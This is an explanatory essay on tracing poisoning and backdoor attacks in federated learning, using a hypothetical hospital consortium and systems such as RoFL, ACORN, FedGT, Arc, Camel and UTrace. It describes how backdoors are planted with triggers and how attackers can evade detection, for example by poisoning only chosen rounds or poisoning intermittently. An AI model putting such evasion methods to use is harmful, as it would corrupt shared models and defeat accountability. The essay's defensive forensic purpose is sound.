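If a proof fails in RoFL, the server discards the update and flags its sender. A failed proof is much stronger evidence than an influence score, since a contributor that follows the protocol can always produce a valid proof. But it shows only that the contributor broke a rule, possibly because of a software error.

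Some kinds of cheating can't be traced to the contributor responsible. Suppose hospital 1 shares a mask of 30 with hospital 2 but uses 35 instead. The sum becomes 21 instead of 16, and the server can't tell which of the two used the wrong mask. RoFL detects that the masks don't cancel, but then abandons the round and retries with other contributors. The protocol in *Secure aggregation against malicious users* (2021) gives a correct sum only if every input lies in a legitimate interval, but the server checks a combined tag for the whole group, so a failed check doesn't identify who caused it.

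Bell and colleagues developed two systems that differ in whether the server can identify a cheating contributor. In ACORN-detect, the contributors jointly prove that their masks cancel. If the proof fails, the server learns that somebody cheated but not who. In ACORN-robust, both members of a pair of contributors must commit to the same mask. If the commitments differ and one of the two is honest, the server can identify the other and remove its update. The researchers proved ACORN-robust secure only for a server that follows the protocol.

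They also compared the overhead of these systems with that of EIFFeL, in which contributors check one another's updates and the server can remove invalid ones. The table shows how much data each contributor has to exchange to compute one sum when 100 contributors each submit 10,000 numbers.

| System | Data per contributor | Whom a failed check identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Updates sent openly | 31 KB | No check needed, as the server sees everything |
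| Secure aggregation without checks | 45 KB | Nobody |
| RoFL | Over 2 MB | The sender of an invalid update, but not of wrong masks |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | The sender of an invalid update |
| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | Nobody |
| ACORN-robust | 365 KB | The sender |

A small consortium has more options than the table suggests. EIFFeL's overhead grows with the square of the number of contributors, so for ten hospitals it would be about 1 MB, a hundredth of the figure in the table.

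Computing the proofs is the larger burden in ACORN. When Bell and colleagues trained an image model with 273,000 parameters, ACORN-detect raised each contributor's time per round, including training, from 21 to 100 seconds. For a text model with 818,000 parameters, it rose from 285 to 520 seconds. The cryptography took about three times as long on a phone as on a laptop. The laptop needed about five minutes for a million 16-bit numbers, a delay a hospital could easily accept. At the same rate, a model with a billion parameters would take over three days per round.

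RoFL and ACORN-detect are supposed to keep updates private even from a malicious server. *Armadillo* (2025), which presents a newer system with input checks, argues that the usual way of proving this works for them only if their commitments have a special property. It also argues that neither work gave a formal proof. Bell and colleagues say the full version of their ACORN paper contains one.

*Armadillo* also doesn't require ordinary contributors to store anything between sums. This makes the system easier to run and helps protect privacy when an attacker takes over different contributors in different rounds. It also means that a hospital may have no keys to give an investigator who later asks for them.

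Other proofs could cover more than the size of an update. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) lists the correct execution of a training step as one possibility. Such a proof would rule out an update that hospital 7 had designed by hand, but not one from honest training on stamped scans, because hospital 7 would have run the training step correctly on false data.

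### Poison that passes the checks

Lycklama and colleagues also tested how well a limit on the length of updates protects a model. They trained one model on handwritten digits, with 30 contributors per round, and another on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 40 per round. Without a limit, one attacker could install a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 for the digits or 100 for the photographs. A suitable limit stopped this attack, even when the attacker used methods designed to get around the limit.

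The limit worked less well against an attacker who took part in every round. It still kept backdoors for common inputs, such as one that made the model label green cars as birds, below 10% accuracy. But backdoors for rare inputs succeeded. One that made the model read European-style sevens as ones reached 50% accuracy after 75 rounds, and one that made it label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks reached 50% after 500. The honest contributors had few or no such images, so their updates did little to correct the model.

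An attacker can also make a common input rare by adding a small pattern of pixels to it. In the experiments, this raised the backdoor's accuracy by more than 85% for the digits and 25% for the photographs. The white square on the tumour scans is the same kind of pattern. Attackers also didn't need to design their updates, because ordinary training on poisoned data worked about as well for rare inputs.

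Lycklama and colleagues consider such persistent attacks unlikely in practice because a server picks phones at random from a huge pool, so an attacker would need to control more than 1% of them to take part regularly. But the ten hospitals all take part in every round, so Hospital 7 could poison every update without controlling any other member. A limit on length is therefore probably much better protection for the keyboard than for the tumour detector.

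A valid proof therefore can't rule out that a hospital poisoned the model. If hospital 7 trained on stamped scans and clipped its updates as instructed, all its proofs would still be valid. The consortium would finish training with valid proofs from all ten hospitals and a model with a backdoor.

### What secure aggregation does not promise

With secure aggregation, the server learns only the sum of the updates, but the sum can reveal one member's update if the server knows all the others. Suppose three hospitals' updates sum to 16. If hospitals 1 and 2 tell the server that they sent 5 and 2, it can subtract these from 16 and learn that hospital 3 sent 9. In a consortium of ten, nine members would have to disclose their updates to expose the tenth's.

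The sum may reveal private data by itself. *SRATTA* (2023) studies federations of organisations and reports that, under realistic assumptions, the combined models alone can reveal training examples and show which came from the same contributor.

A dishonest server is a more serious threat. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that such a server can recover an individual contributor's update, however many others take part. The attack works even if the aggregation protocol is perfect, because it exploits how federated learning uses the protocol. Bell and colleagues assume in their proofs that nobody carries out this attack, but say that known defences would work with their systems.

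The protocols can also have flaws. In *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning*, Zhang, Behnia and colleagues (2024) found that a published protocol exposed information about the updates it was supposed to hide, because it reused secret masks in every round to save time.

A consortium can therefore lose accountability without gaining all the privacy it expected. If its server is honest, nobody can examine the individual updates after an attack. A dishonest server may be able to read them anyway, but an update obtained that way would be poor evidence against hospital 7, because the operator would have to admit to breaking the rules and the other hospitals couldn't easily check that it hadn't invented the update.

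## Finding a culprit from sums over groups of contributors

Secure aggregation hides each update, but the server still knows which contributors each sum covers. If the participants change between rounds, investigators can compare the sums from rounds that a hospital joined with those from rounds it missed. They can't do this if the same ten hospitals take part in every round, because every sum then has the same ten suspects.

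Suppose five of the ten hospitals, chosen at random, take part in each round. Hospital 7 poisons every round it attends, and investigators can tell which rounds were bad. In any one round, a given innocent hospital has a 4/9 chance of matching hospital 7's attendance, whether present or absent. The chance that any of the nine innocent hospitals matches it in all ten of the first ten rounds is at most 0.3%, so investigators can almost certainly identify the culprit from the attendance record.

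The same reasoning can narrow the search among a million phones. If 10,000 take part in each round and three rounds are poisoned, the phone responsible and, on average, one other will have taken part in all three. But an attacker who controls many phones could use different ones in each round.

A hospital can also choose which rounds to poison. If hospital 7 knows who is attending and poisons only the rounds that include hospital 3, the bad rounds are exactly those that both attended. The record is then equally consistent with either hospital being the culprit, however many rounds there are.

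### Scoring contributors by the rounds they attended

Real rounds are rarely so easy to classify, since accuracy goes up and down for innocent reasons too. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, describe the problem as a set of linear equations, one for each round:

$$v_i = \sum_n a_{i,n} u_n + e_i$$

Here v is the quality of the sum in round i, u is the quality of contributor n's data, a is 1 if that contributor took part and 0 if not, and e is random error. These equations are hard to solve directly because a model improves less and less as training goes on, so the server would need to know how much improvement to expect in each round.

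The researchers instead used three rules. After each round, the server measures how much the model's accuracy on test data changed. The participants in a round gain a point if it improved the model more than the previous round did. They lose a point if it improved the model less than the following round did, and another if the model got worse. For example, if accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, falls to 63% and then rises to 66%, participants in the second round lose two points and participants in the third gain one.

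Pejó and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with two types of neural network. They used groups of 5, 25 and 100 contributors, of whom 2, 5 and 10 respectively took part in each of 100 rounds. To create differences in quality, they randomised all of the worst contributor's labels, none of the best contributor's, and a steadily decreasing share for those in between. The inferred ranking correlated positively with the true one in all 12 combinations of dataset, network and group size, but the correlation was weaker with more contributors.

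They also tested the scores on contributors who misbehaved. A single attacker who sent the exact opposite of its correct update scored 23 to 27 points below the honest average among 5 contributors, but only about 1 to 6 points below among 100. With 100 contributors, each one takes part in only about ten rounds, so there is much less evidence about it. Free riders, who sent updates of zero, were harder to spot. In one of the four tests with a single free rider among 25 contributors, the free rider scored the same as the honest average.

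A low score may justify a closer look at a contributor, but someone ranks last even when everyone is honest. The scores also depend on overall accuracy, which a backdoor can leave unchanged.

Once the hospitals have found the stamped scan, they could replace accuracy with a more relevant measure, which is how far each round pushed the shared model towards calling that scan healthy. If they kept the model from every round, they could calculate these pushes and use the linear equations to estimate each hospital's average contribution. With half of the hospitals attending each round, the standard error of this estimate after T rounds is about 2τ/√T, where τ is the standard deviation of the ordinary variation between rounds. After 64 rounds, a poisoned push of size τ would equal four standard errors.

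### Reputations that build up over training

Two later systems use records of who took part in each round to exclude attackers during training. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) describes a reputation scheme that needs only the combined model. Before each round, selected contributors measure the current model's loss on their own data. If the average loss is more than 25% above the last approved model's, the server restores the approved model and multiplies the reputation of everyone who took part in the bad round by 0.85. Otherwise, it multiplies their reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. Contributors with low reputations are less likely to be selected again.

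Assumpcao and Villas tested this on synthetic data with 12 contributors, one of whom sent random noise or reversed updates. The attacker's reputation stayed around 0.05, while every honest contributor's was at least 0.85. The model reached about 80% accuracy, roughly the same as without an attacker.

An attacker could do much better by misbehaving less often. One good round more than makes up for a bad one, because 0.85 × 1.2 is 1.02. An attacker who poisoned every second round it attended would never fall below 0.85, if its other rounds were approved. The scheme also relies on contributors to report their own losses honestly, so a false report of a huge loss could make the server discard a good round and penalise the innocent participants. The researchers left backdoors for future work, and a backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary predictions would probably not raise the average loss by 25%.

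Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SMTFL*, collect evidence faster by dividing all contributors into new groups of three in every round. The server scores each group by how its combined update changes the model's accuracy, and excludes contributors whose total score falls too low. In tests with 150 contributors, a quarter of them malicious in the default setting, the system found over 95% of the attackers and wrongly flagged at most 5% of honest contributors. With about 112 honest contributors, that could still mean five false accusations. The researchers assumed that attackers misbehave in every round. The small groups also limit privacy, because each update is hidden among only three.

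### How the same comparison exposes honest updates

Changing the participants between rounds can also reveal what honest hospitals sent, even when the cryptography works correctly. Suppose three hospitals send 5, 2 and 9 respectively whenever they take part, and two take part in each round. Over three rounds, the server sees sums of 7 for hospitals 1 and 2, 14 for hospitals 1 and 3, and 11 for hospitals 2 and 3. It can add the first two sums, subtract the third and halve the result to get 5, the value hospital 1 sent.

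*Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) showed that a server may be able to recover individual updates from group sums even without a list of who took part in each round. It needs only summary statistics, such as how often each contributor participated in every block of ten rounds. The method treats each contributor's attendance as an unknown list of ones and zeros, and searches for lists that fit both the sums and the statistics. Least squares then gives the individual updates. In a test with artificial updates that stayed the same from round to round, the method recovered the full attendance of 1,024 contributors.

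Real updates change from round to round, which makes this harder. Lam and colleagues tested 100 contributors on CIFAR-10 over 200 rounds, with a tenth taking part in each. When the server dishonestly kept sending the same model, the method fully recovered the attendance lists in most settings. When the model changed normally and the learning rate was low, the method succeeded if contributors made one pass through their data per round but failed if they made 32. At a learning rate ten times higher, the method usually failed even with few passes.

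As Lam and colleagues point out, an investigator who has the server's exact attendance lists can use a simple linear regression to estimate each contributor's average update. This average could be good evidence against a hospital that persistently poisoned its updates. The regression requires at least as many rounds as contributors, which is easy for ten hospitals but impractical for a million phones.

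But anyone with the sums and the lists can estimate the honest hospitals' average updates in the same way. Pejó and colleagues consider the leak of information about data quality a flaw in federated learning. Their simplest remedy, having everyone take part in every round, would also remove the evidence against hospital 7.

### Overlapping groups in a single round

A consortium can get some of this evidence without leaving anyone out of training. In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025) adapt group testing, a method for finding a few infected people by testing mixed samples from overlapping groups. They designed FedGT for federations of up to about 50 organisations.

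The server assigns contributors to overlapping groups and runs secure aggregation within each group, so it sees one sum per group. It tests each sum for signs of poisoning. It then decodes the combined test results to work out which contributors are probably malicious, and continues training without them.

The paper's small example has five contributors and two groups, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 5}. If only contributor 1 is malicious and the tests are perfect, the first group tests positive and the second tests negative. The negative result clears contributors 2, 3 and 5, so at least one of 1 and 4 must be malicious. The results can't distinguish between 1 and 4 because they belong to exactly the same groups. The table shows the possibilities if there is at most one culprit.

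| Group {1, 2, 4} | Group {2, 3, 5} | Possible culprits |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | None |
| Positive | Negative | 1 or 4 |
| Negative | Positive | 3 or 5 |
| Positive | Positive | 2 |

If there may be more than one culprit, two positive results could also mean that 1 and 3 are guilty and 2 is innocent.

Real tests are sometimes wrong, so the decoder calculates each contributor's probability of being malicious. Suppose this probability starts at 20% and each test is wrong 5% of the time. If the first group tests positive and the second negative, the probability rises to 49% each for contributors 1 and 4. It falls to 5% for contributor 2 and about 2% each for contributors 3 and 5.

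Xhemrishi and colleagues tried two rules for using these probabilities to decide whom to flag. The counting rule estimates the number of culprits from the number of negative tests and flags that many of the most suspicious contributors. The threshold rule flags everyone against whom the evidence passes a set level, which catches more culprits but also flags more innocent contributors.

### How much privacy the groups give up

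Sums over overlapping groups can expose a single contributor's update. If the server knows the sums for {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2}, it can subtract one from the other and read contributor 3's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues proved that their scheme gives updates the same protection as secure aggregation among r contributors, where r is the smallest number of contributors whose updates the server can isolate by combining the group sums.

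In the five-contributor example, each sum covers three updates. Subtracting one sum from the other cancels contributor 2's update but leaves the other four, and any other combination of the two sums includes all five. The smallest number of updates is therefore r = 3.

If each group has one contributor, r is 1 and the server sees every update, as in ordinary federated learning. If all n contributors are in one group, r is n and the server can't identify anyone.

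The proof covers only the group sums. Suppose the server flags contributor 1 and then asks for the sum of contributors 2, 3, 4 and 5's updates from the same round. It can subtract the sum for {2, 3, 5} to get contributor 4's update. The consortium should therefore check every sum it plans to release for that round, including those it uses to continue training.

Ten hospitals could use four groups of six, in which every hospital belongs to a different combination of groups:

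| Group | Hospitals |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| B | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| C | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| D | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

If hospital 7 is the only culprit and the tests are perfect, groups A, B and C test positive and group D tests negative. No other single hospital would produce this result. For this design r = 6, so four additional sums would identify a lone poisoner while hiding each update among six. If the server also learned the total for all ten hospitals, it could subtract group A's sum to get the sum for the other four, which would reduce r to 4.

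But the same result would appear if hospitals 1 and 2 had colluded. Hospital 1 would contaminate groups A and B, and hospital 2 would contaminate A and C. An investigator who assumed a lone culprit would wrongly accuse hospital 7, even though every test was correct.

### Results with 15 and 30 contributors

Xhemrishi and colleagues ran most of their experiments with 15 contributors, up to five of them malicious. They used eight groups of four, with r = 4, and tested the groups in only one round of training. With an efficient protocol, that round required about twice as much communication as an ordinary one.

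The server measured how well each group's combined model recognised the attacked class in 100 validation examples, and summarised the relevant weights in the model's last layer as a single number. It then clustered groups with similar results, treating the cluster with the best average performance as clean and all other groups as contaminated.

The attackers trained on mislabelled data, with ones labelled as sevens in MNIST, horses as deer in CIFAR-10, and melanomas as harmless moles in ISIC2019, a collection of photographs of skin lesions. *FedGT* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives the share of these images that the final model misclassified as the attackers wanted. The last column shows the result if the server knew the culprits and excluded them.

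| Dataset | Malicious contributors | No defence | Counting rule | Threshold rule | Culprits known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 5.7% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 17.6% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 38.4% | about 18.5% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| ISIC2019 | 0 | 25.9% | 16.1% | 15.9% | 25.0% |
| ISIC2019 | 3 | 30.5% | 18.7% | 19.1% | 21.3% |
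| ISIC2019 | 5 | 38.7% | 22.7% | 17.7% | 20.0% |

The threshold rule works well as a defence. With five attackers on CIFAR-10, it removed nearly all of the attack's effect. It performed similarly well in a larger test with 30 contributors, six of them malicious, in 12 groups of six.

The results are less convincing as a basis for accusations. Xhemrishi and colleagues averaged the rates of missed culprits and false alarms, each measured as a share of all 15 contributors. The counting rule averaged between 8% and 9% on all three datasets, or two to three misjudged contributors per run. The threshold rule averaged 11% on MNIST, 14% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on ISIC2019, or about three, four and six contributors. The average doesn't show how many of the misjudged contributors were innocent.

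False alarms can look like success. In the ISIC2019 experiment with no attackers, FedGT reduced the share of melanomas classified as moles from 26% to 16%, so it must have excluded innocent contributors. The researchers explain that some contributors had very unusual data that made the shared model worse. Excluding them may help the model, but it would be unfair to call them poisoners.

### Where the group tests fail

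The tests become less informative as the number of culprits grows. If every group contains a culprit and every test is correct, all the results are positive and FedGT flags everyone. Its groups are designed to keep the chance of this at or below 20% with up to five randomly placed culprits among 15 contributors. The test FedGT actually uses fails differently, because it always treats the best-performing cluster as clean. If every group were contaminated, it would clear members of the least contaminated groups, including the culprits among them.

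Individual tests can also be wrong. In the mislabelling experiments, the error rate was 5% on MNIST, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on ISIC2019. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the eight tests is wrong is 36%, 54% and 82% respectively. The high rate on ISIC2019 was largely due to differences between honest contributors, who used different imaging systems. Ten real hospitals would probably differ in similar ways.

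The server also needs validation data that resembles the contributors' data. A hundred scans may be easy to find for a common disease but not for a rare one. The hospitals could instead test the group models on their own patients' scans, but a dishonest hospital could then report false results.

Backdoors pose a more basic problem because the defenders don't know the trigger during training. Mislabelling horses makes a group's model worse at recognising ordinary horses, which the server can measure. But a model that ignores tumours next to a white square may still find all the tumours in the validation scans, and FedGT would then detect nothing wrong with hospital 7's groups.

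The consortium could save the group sums from each round and test them again after discovering the stamped scan. Investigators would add each sum to that round's shared model and measure how much it increased the backdoor's success rate. This should be a much better test than measuring ordinary accuracy. However, if hospital 7 knew that the server would form groups only in round five, it could evade the test by training on clean data in that round.

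If the groups stay the same in every round, combining sums saved from different rounds does not isolate any smaller set of hospitals than one round's sums do, so r stays the same for their average updates. But hospitals that share all their groups, like contributors 1 and 4, remain indistinguishable. Changing the groups between rounds would eventually separate them, but would also let the server estimate every hospital's average update, as in gradient disaggregation.

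### Adding noise to the group sums

If the consortium also uses differential privacy, noise makes each group test less reliable. Averaging over six hospitals instead of ten makes the noise 1.7 times as large. In the four-group design, some hospitals contribute the same update to three sums, so keeping their privacy guarantee unchanged requires increasing the noise by a further factor of √3. Each group's average would then be nearly three times as noisy as the ten-hospital average in an ordinary round.

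Even an investigator who knew the trigger would often get wrong results from a single round. Suppose the poison adds C to a sum in a known direction, honest updates add nothing in that direction, and the noise there has a standard deviation of C. If the investigator calls a group contaminated whenever its noisy sum in that direction exceeds C/2, each test is wrong 31% of the time, and all four tests are correct only 23% of the time. More rounds would help, but the consortium would have to accept a weaker overall privacy guarantee.

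The published experiments on FedGT and quality inference did not include this noise. Pejó and colleagues expected that differential privacy for whole contributors would hide the quality of their data and greatly reduce accuracy, but did not measure the effect. Lam and colleagues measured how noise affects gradient disaggregation. In simulations with 100 contributors, they added random noise to each update, and the method could still recover everyone's attendance if it used more of the model's parameters. This suggests that noise in each parameter may not be enough to hide who took part, since even small models have thousands of parameters. The result doesn't show that a noisy group test can identify a poisoner, because the poison may affect only one direction, in which case more parameters provide no further evidence of it.

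## Committing to data first and investigating under encryption later

Overlapping groups recover evidence by showing the server more sums. A consortium can also run the traceback while keeping every hospital's data hidden. Each hospital commits to its scans before training. If someone later finds a backdoor, several servers run the investigation together without being able to read the scans, and they reveal only a verdict, such as the name of one hospital.

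The servers use multi-party computation, which works on numbers split into random-looking shares. Suppose hospital 7 splits the number 9 among three servers, working modulo 100. It sends them 62, 71 and 76, which add up to 209, or 9 modulo 100. Any two of these shares reveal nothing about the 9. If hospital 3 splits the number 5 into 40, 18 and 47, each server can add its two shares, giving 2, 89 and 23. These are shares of 14, the correct sum. Multiplying hidden numbers requires the servers to exchange messages, and training a neural network takes a huge number of multiplications, so training this way is slow.

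In this design the hospitals send shares of their scans to the servers, which do all the training. So Hospital 7 can no longer send a crafted update, but it can still supply stamped scans labelled "healthy".

### Receipts for data, model and prediction

Hiding the data makes a later investigation harder. If the servers deleted their shares after training, the hospitals have to enter their scans again, and hospital 7 could enter clean ones instead. Even an auditor whom everyone trusts with the raw data couldn't detect the swap.

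*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called Arc that closes this gap with receipts. The training receipt contains commitments to each hospital's dataset, the finished model and the random numbers used in training. The random numbers matter because someone who controls the order of the training data can manipulate the model through that order alone. The hospitals and the servers sign the receipt. When a radiologist submits a scan to the model, Arc adds commitments to the scan and the prediction, and she keeps the extended receipt.

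If the prediction turns out to be wrong, she can request an audit. She enters the scan and the prediction, the model's owner enters the model, and the hospitals enter their data. The servers check every input against the receipt before they compute anything. This confirms that the data produced this model and that the model produced this prediction. If an input doesn't match, Arc can identify who supplied it.

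Checking a large dataset against a short commitment is the difficult step. The usual commitment is a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, but recomputing a hash on hidden data is very slow. Arc instead treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial. Suppose a hospital committed to the numbers 5, 2 and 9, modulo 101. The polynomial is

$$g(b) = 5b + 2b^2 + 9b^3$$

During the audit, the servers choose a random b, say 3, and evaluate the polynomial on the hidden data. The hospital must prove that the polynomial it committed to has the same value there. The original data gives 74. If the hospital has replaced the 9 with a 4, the servers get 40, and the proof fails. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, and the real modulus is very large, so a hospital has practically no chance of passing the check with altered data. Arc also adds a random mask to the value, which would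 otherwise reveal something about the data.

Lycklama and colleagues compared this check with a hash and with a method that commits to every number separately. For an image model with 3.9 million parameters, the servers took 15 hours to make one pass through the training data, before any checks.

| Method | Time added to one pass | Size of a prediction receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Arc | 4.1 minutes | 720 bytes |
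| Hash | 9.8 hours | 608 bytes |
| Separate commitments | 8 days | 5 GB |

Arc's receipts stay the same size however large the model and dataset are, so a clinic can easily keep one for every prediction.

### When a party stops the audit

A guilty hospital could also try to prevent the audit from finishing. The fastest protocols for multi-party computation stop when someone deviates from the rules, but they don't show who did it. That may be acceptable during training, when everyone wants a model. In an audit, it would let the guilty hospital block the investigation repeatedly without consequences.

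Arc therefore requires identifiable abort, meaning the servers can identify who caused a failure. Such protocols are slower, so Arc first runs a faster protocol without identifiable abort and switches to one with it only if the first run fails. The commitments guarantee that everyone uses the same inputs in the second run.

Arc still has two limits. Only the servers running the audit can identify who caused the failure, because letting everyone else verify it would add too much overhead. A hospital without its own server would have to trust their result. The finding also shows only that a party failed to cooperate. Arc can't distinguish a hospital that destroyed evidence from one that had to delete its scans under a retention rule, because neither can enter the scans again.

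The commitment does not show whether the data is good. If hospital 7 commits to stamped scans, its commitment is still valid, but the hospital can no longer deny having used those scans.

### One organisation with all the data

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a related system for a single organisation that already holds all the training data. The organisation publishes commitments to its data and to the finished model, with a zero-knowledge proof that training on the data produced the model. Anyone can then propose a calculation on the hidden data and model, and the organisation publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct.

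Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but producing one takes much longer. In one test, producing the proof for a training step on a single image took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The cheapest audit of an image classifier cost $108.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZKAudit doesn't protect against poisoned data. The ten hospitals formed a consortium because they may not show anyone their scans, so they can't pool them at one trusted operator. If they could, the operator could use ZKAudit to prove that it trained the model correctly on the scans it received. This would help to clear the operator, and a suitable calculation could then search the committed scans for a culprit.

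### Removing one hospital at a time

Once the data is fixed, the servers need a way to trace the poisoning without reading the data. They could remove one hospital's data from the model and see whether the error disappears, but retraining ten times under multi-party computation would be extremely slow. Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues proposed a faster method, called Camel, in *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*. It uses approximate unlearning, in which the servers train the finished model a little further so that its predictions on one hospital's data become uncertain but it keeps what it learned from the others. If the model no longer classifies the stamped scan as healthy after unlearning hospital 7's data, hospital 7 becomes the suspect.

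*Poison Forensics*, by Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, had used the same kind of unlearning to trace an attack to individual records, discarding groups of innocent records until only the poisoned ones remained. Camel reports on whole datasets instead, which reveals less about patients.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) reports that practical unlearning methods fail to remove the poison completely and currently offer limited benefit over retraining. This is a serious problem for repairing a model, but less so for Camel, which needs only a measurable difference between the guilty hospital and the others.

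Exact retraining would actually be worse when several hospitals hold the same poison. Suppose hospitals 3 and 7 each supplied 250 stamped scans. If the servers retrain without hospital 7, the model still learns the backdoor from hospital 3, and vice versa, so both hospitals appear innocent. Rose and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised case. If a fraction q of the data is poisoned, training minimises

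$$(1-q)\,L_{\text{clean}}(w) + q\,L_{\text{poison}}(w)$$

where each L is the average loss on one kind of data. A backdoor rarely conflicts with clean data, because clean scans have no stamp, so a large enough model can make both losses as small as possible at once. The best models are then the same for every q between 0 and 1. Removing one of two poisoned datasets changes q but doesn't change which models are best.

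The servers could remove several hospitals at a time, but ten hospitals form 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 210 groups of four.

Approximate unlearning holds up better, because it trains the model to doubt the stamped scans it is unlearning, and this also affects the identical scans that remain. In the simplified analysis by Rose and colleagues, a model with ten possible labels gives the attacker's label a confidence c before unlearning. If the servers unlearn a fraction f of the poison, the confidence becomes

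$$c + f\,(0.1 - c)$$

If four hospitals are equally responsible for the poisoning, f is a quarter, and unlearning one of them lowers a confidence of 100% to 77.5%. Unlearning an innocent hospital leaves the confidence at 100%, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

An attacker can shrink this difference by giving many stamped images random labels. Suppose this lowers c to 20%, which still makes the attacker's label the top prediction when the remaining 80% is spread across the other nine. Unlearning one of four culprits then lowers the confidence only to 17.5%. When Rose and colleagues tried such an attack with a single culprit, an unlearning score like Camel's identified it 22% of the time, but with four culprits it identified none.

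### Averaging each hospital's most suspicious records

Rose and colleagues designed UTrace to avoid this weakness. Like FLForensics, it measures how far each contribution pushed the model towards the mistake, but it scores single records instead of updates. For a training record z and the misclassified input x with its wrong label, the score is

$$I(z, x) = \sum_t \eta_t \, \frac{\nabla \ell(z; w_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(x; w_t)}{\lVert \nabla \ell(z; w_t) \rVert \, \lVert \nabla \ell(x; w_t) \rVert}$$

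where t runs over the saved checkpoints, η is the learning rate and w is the model at that checkpoint. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if learning from z pushes the model in exactly the direction that makes the mistake on x more likely, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. At a given checkpoint it depends only on z and x, so identical poison at another hospital doesn't lower it.

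A hospital's score is the average over its k highest-scoring records:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} I_{i,(j)}$$

Here I_{i,(j)} is the j-th highest record score at hospital i. Averaging over all records would dilute the effect of the poisoned ones. Suppose hospital 7 has 5,000 scans, of which 50 are poisoned and score 0.8, while every other scan in the consortium scores 0.1. Its overall average is 0.107, barely above the 0.1 of an innocent hospital. With k = 32, hospital 7's score is 0.8.

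Detection depends heavily on the choice of k. For one backdoor with four culprits, the detection rate fell from nearly 100% at k = 32 to under 40% at k = 64, while another attack was easiest to detect at k = 256. Investigators don't know the attack in advance, and trying several values of k until one produces a suspect would increase the risk of a false accusation.

### Keeping sketches instead of scans

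UTrace can work without asking the hospitals for their data again. During training, the servers compute the gradients of every record at each checkpoint and save them, still split into shares. Saving them in full would be impractical because, with 11 million parameters, 50,000 images, 50 checkpoints and four bytes per number, they would fill about 110 terabytes.

The servers therefore use only the gradient of the model's last layer or two and compress it into a sketch of, for example, 64 numbers. They multiply the gradient by a matrix G of random numbers, chosen so that on average

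$$(Gu)\cdot(Gv) = u \cdot v$$

for any two gradients u and v. The sketches fill about 0.6 GB in the same example and still allow the servers to estimate the cosines. For two unrelated gradients, a single estimate is typically off by about 0.125. UTrace draws a new matrix at every checkpoint, so these errors partly cancel, and over 50 equally weighted checkpoints the typical error falls to about 0.02.

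Hospital 7 can't replace its scans after the fact or block the investigation by claiming to have lost them, because the sketches already exist. But the consortium has to protect the shares of the sketches for as long as it may want to investigate. If enough of the parties holding shares collude, they can reconstruct the sketches, which contain information about patients' scans even after the hospitals have deleted the scans. Arc avoids storing secret shares long term because maintaining them and passing them to new parties could be complicated. Rose and colleagues suggest adding commitments like Arc's to UTrace, mainly to guard against false complaints.

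### How often UTrace finds the culprits

Rose and colleagues tested UTrace with ten data owners, one to four of them malicious. They trained clean models and set the accusation threshold at a level that only 0.1% of innocent owners exceeded.

The four attacks on CIFAR-10 differ in how visible the poison is. BadNets pastes a trigger onto images and changes their labels, as with the stamped tumour scans. The subpopulation attack mislabels a group of similar images. Witches' Brew keeps the correct labels but alters the images slightly, so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image. Sleeper Agent uses similar alterations to install a trigger. The table shows the share of culprits that each method identified.

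| Attack | Poisoned images | UTrace, 1 culprit | UTrace, 4 culprits | Unlearning, 1 culprit | Unlearning, 4 culprits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2,500 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation | 1,000 | 72% | 24% | 92% | 2% |
| Witches' Brew | 500 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 500 | 35% | 0.2% | 79% | 9% |

UTrace wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of innocent owners in these tests, and at most 0.02% in the BadNets tests. Unlearning found every culprit in the BadNets tests, but it wrongly flagged 2.5% of innocent owners when there was one culprit. With nine innocent hospitals, that rate could give up to a 22% chance of wrongly flagging at least one.

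For Witches' Brew, UTrace's detection rate fell from 50% with one culprit to 19% with two, 1% with three and zero with four. Yet the owner with the highest score was guilty in all of these tests. The scores were useful evidence, but they were often too weak to pass a threshold strict enough for an accusation. The hospitals could still use such a ranking to decide whose scans to inspect first.

UTrace also did well on other kinds of data. It found 81% of culprits in one attack on film reviews and 98% in one on malware detection, compared with 5% and 6% for unlearning. But unlearning did better than UTrace on pictures of clothing, where it ranked the culprits perfectly. UTrace's detection of BadNets fell to 43% with 20 owners and eight culprits.

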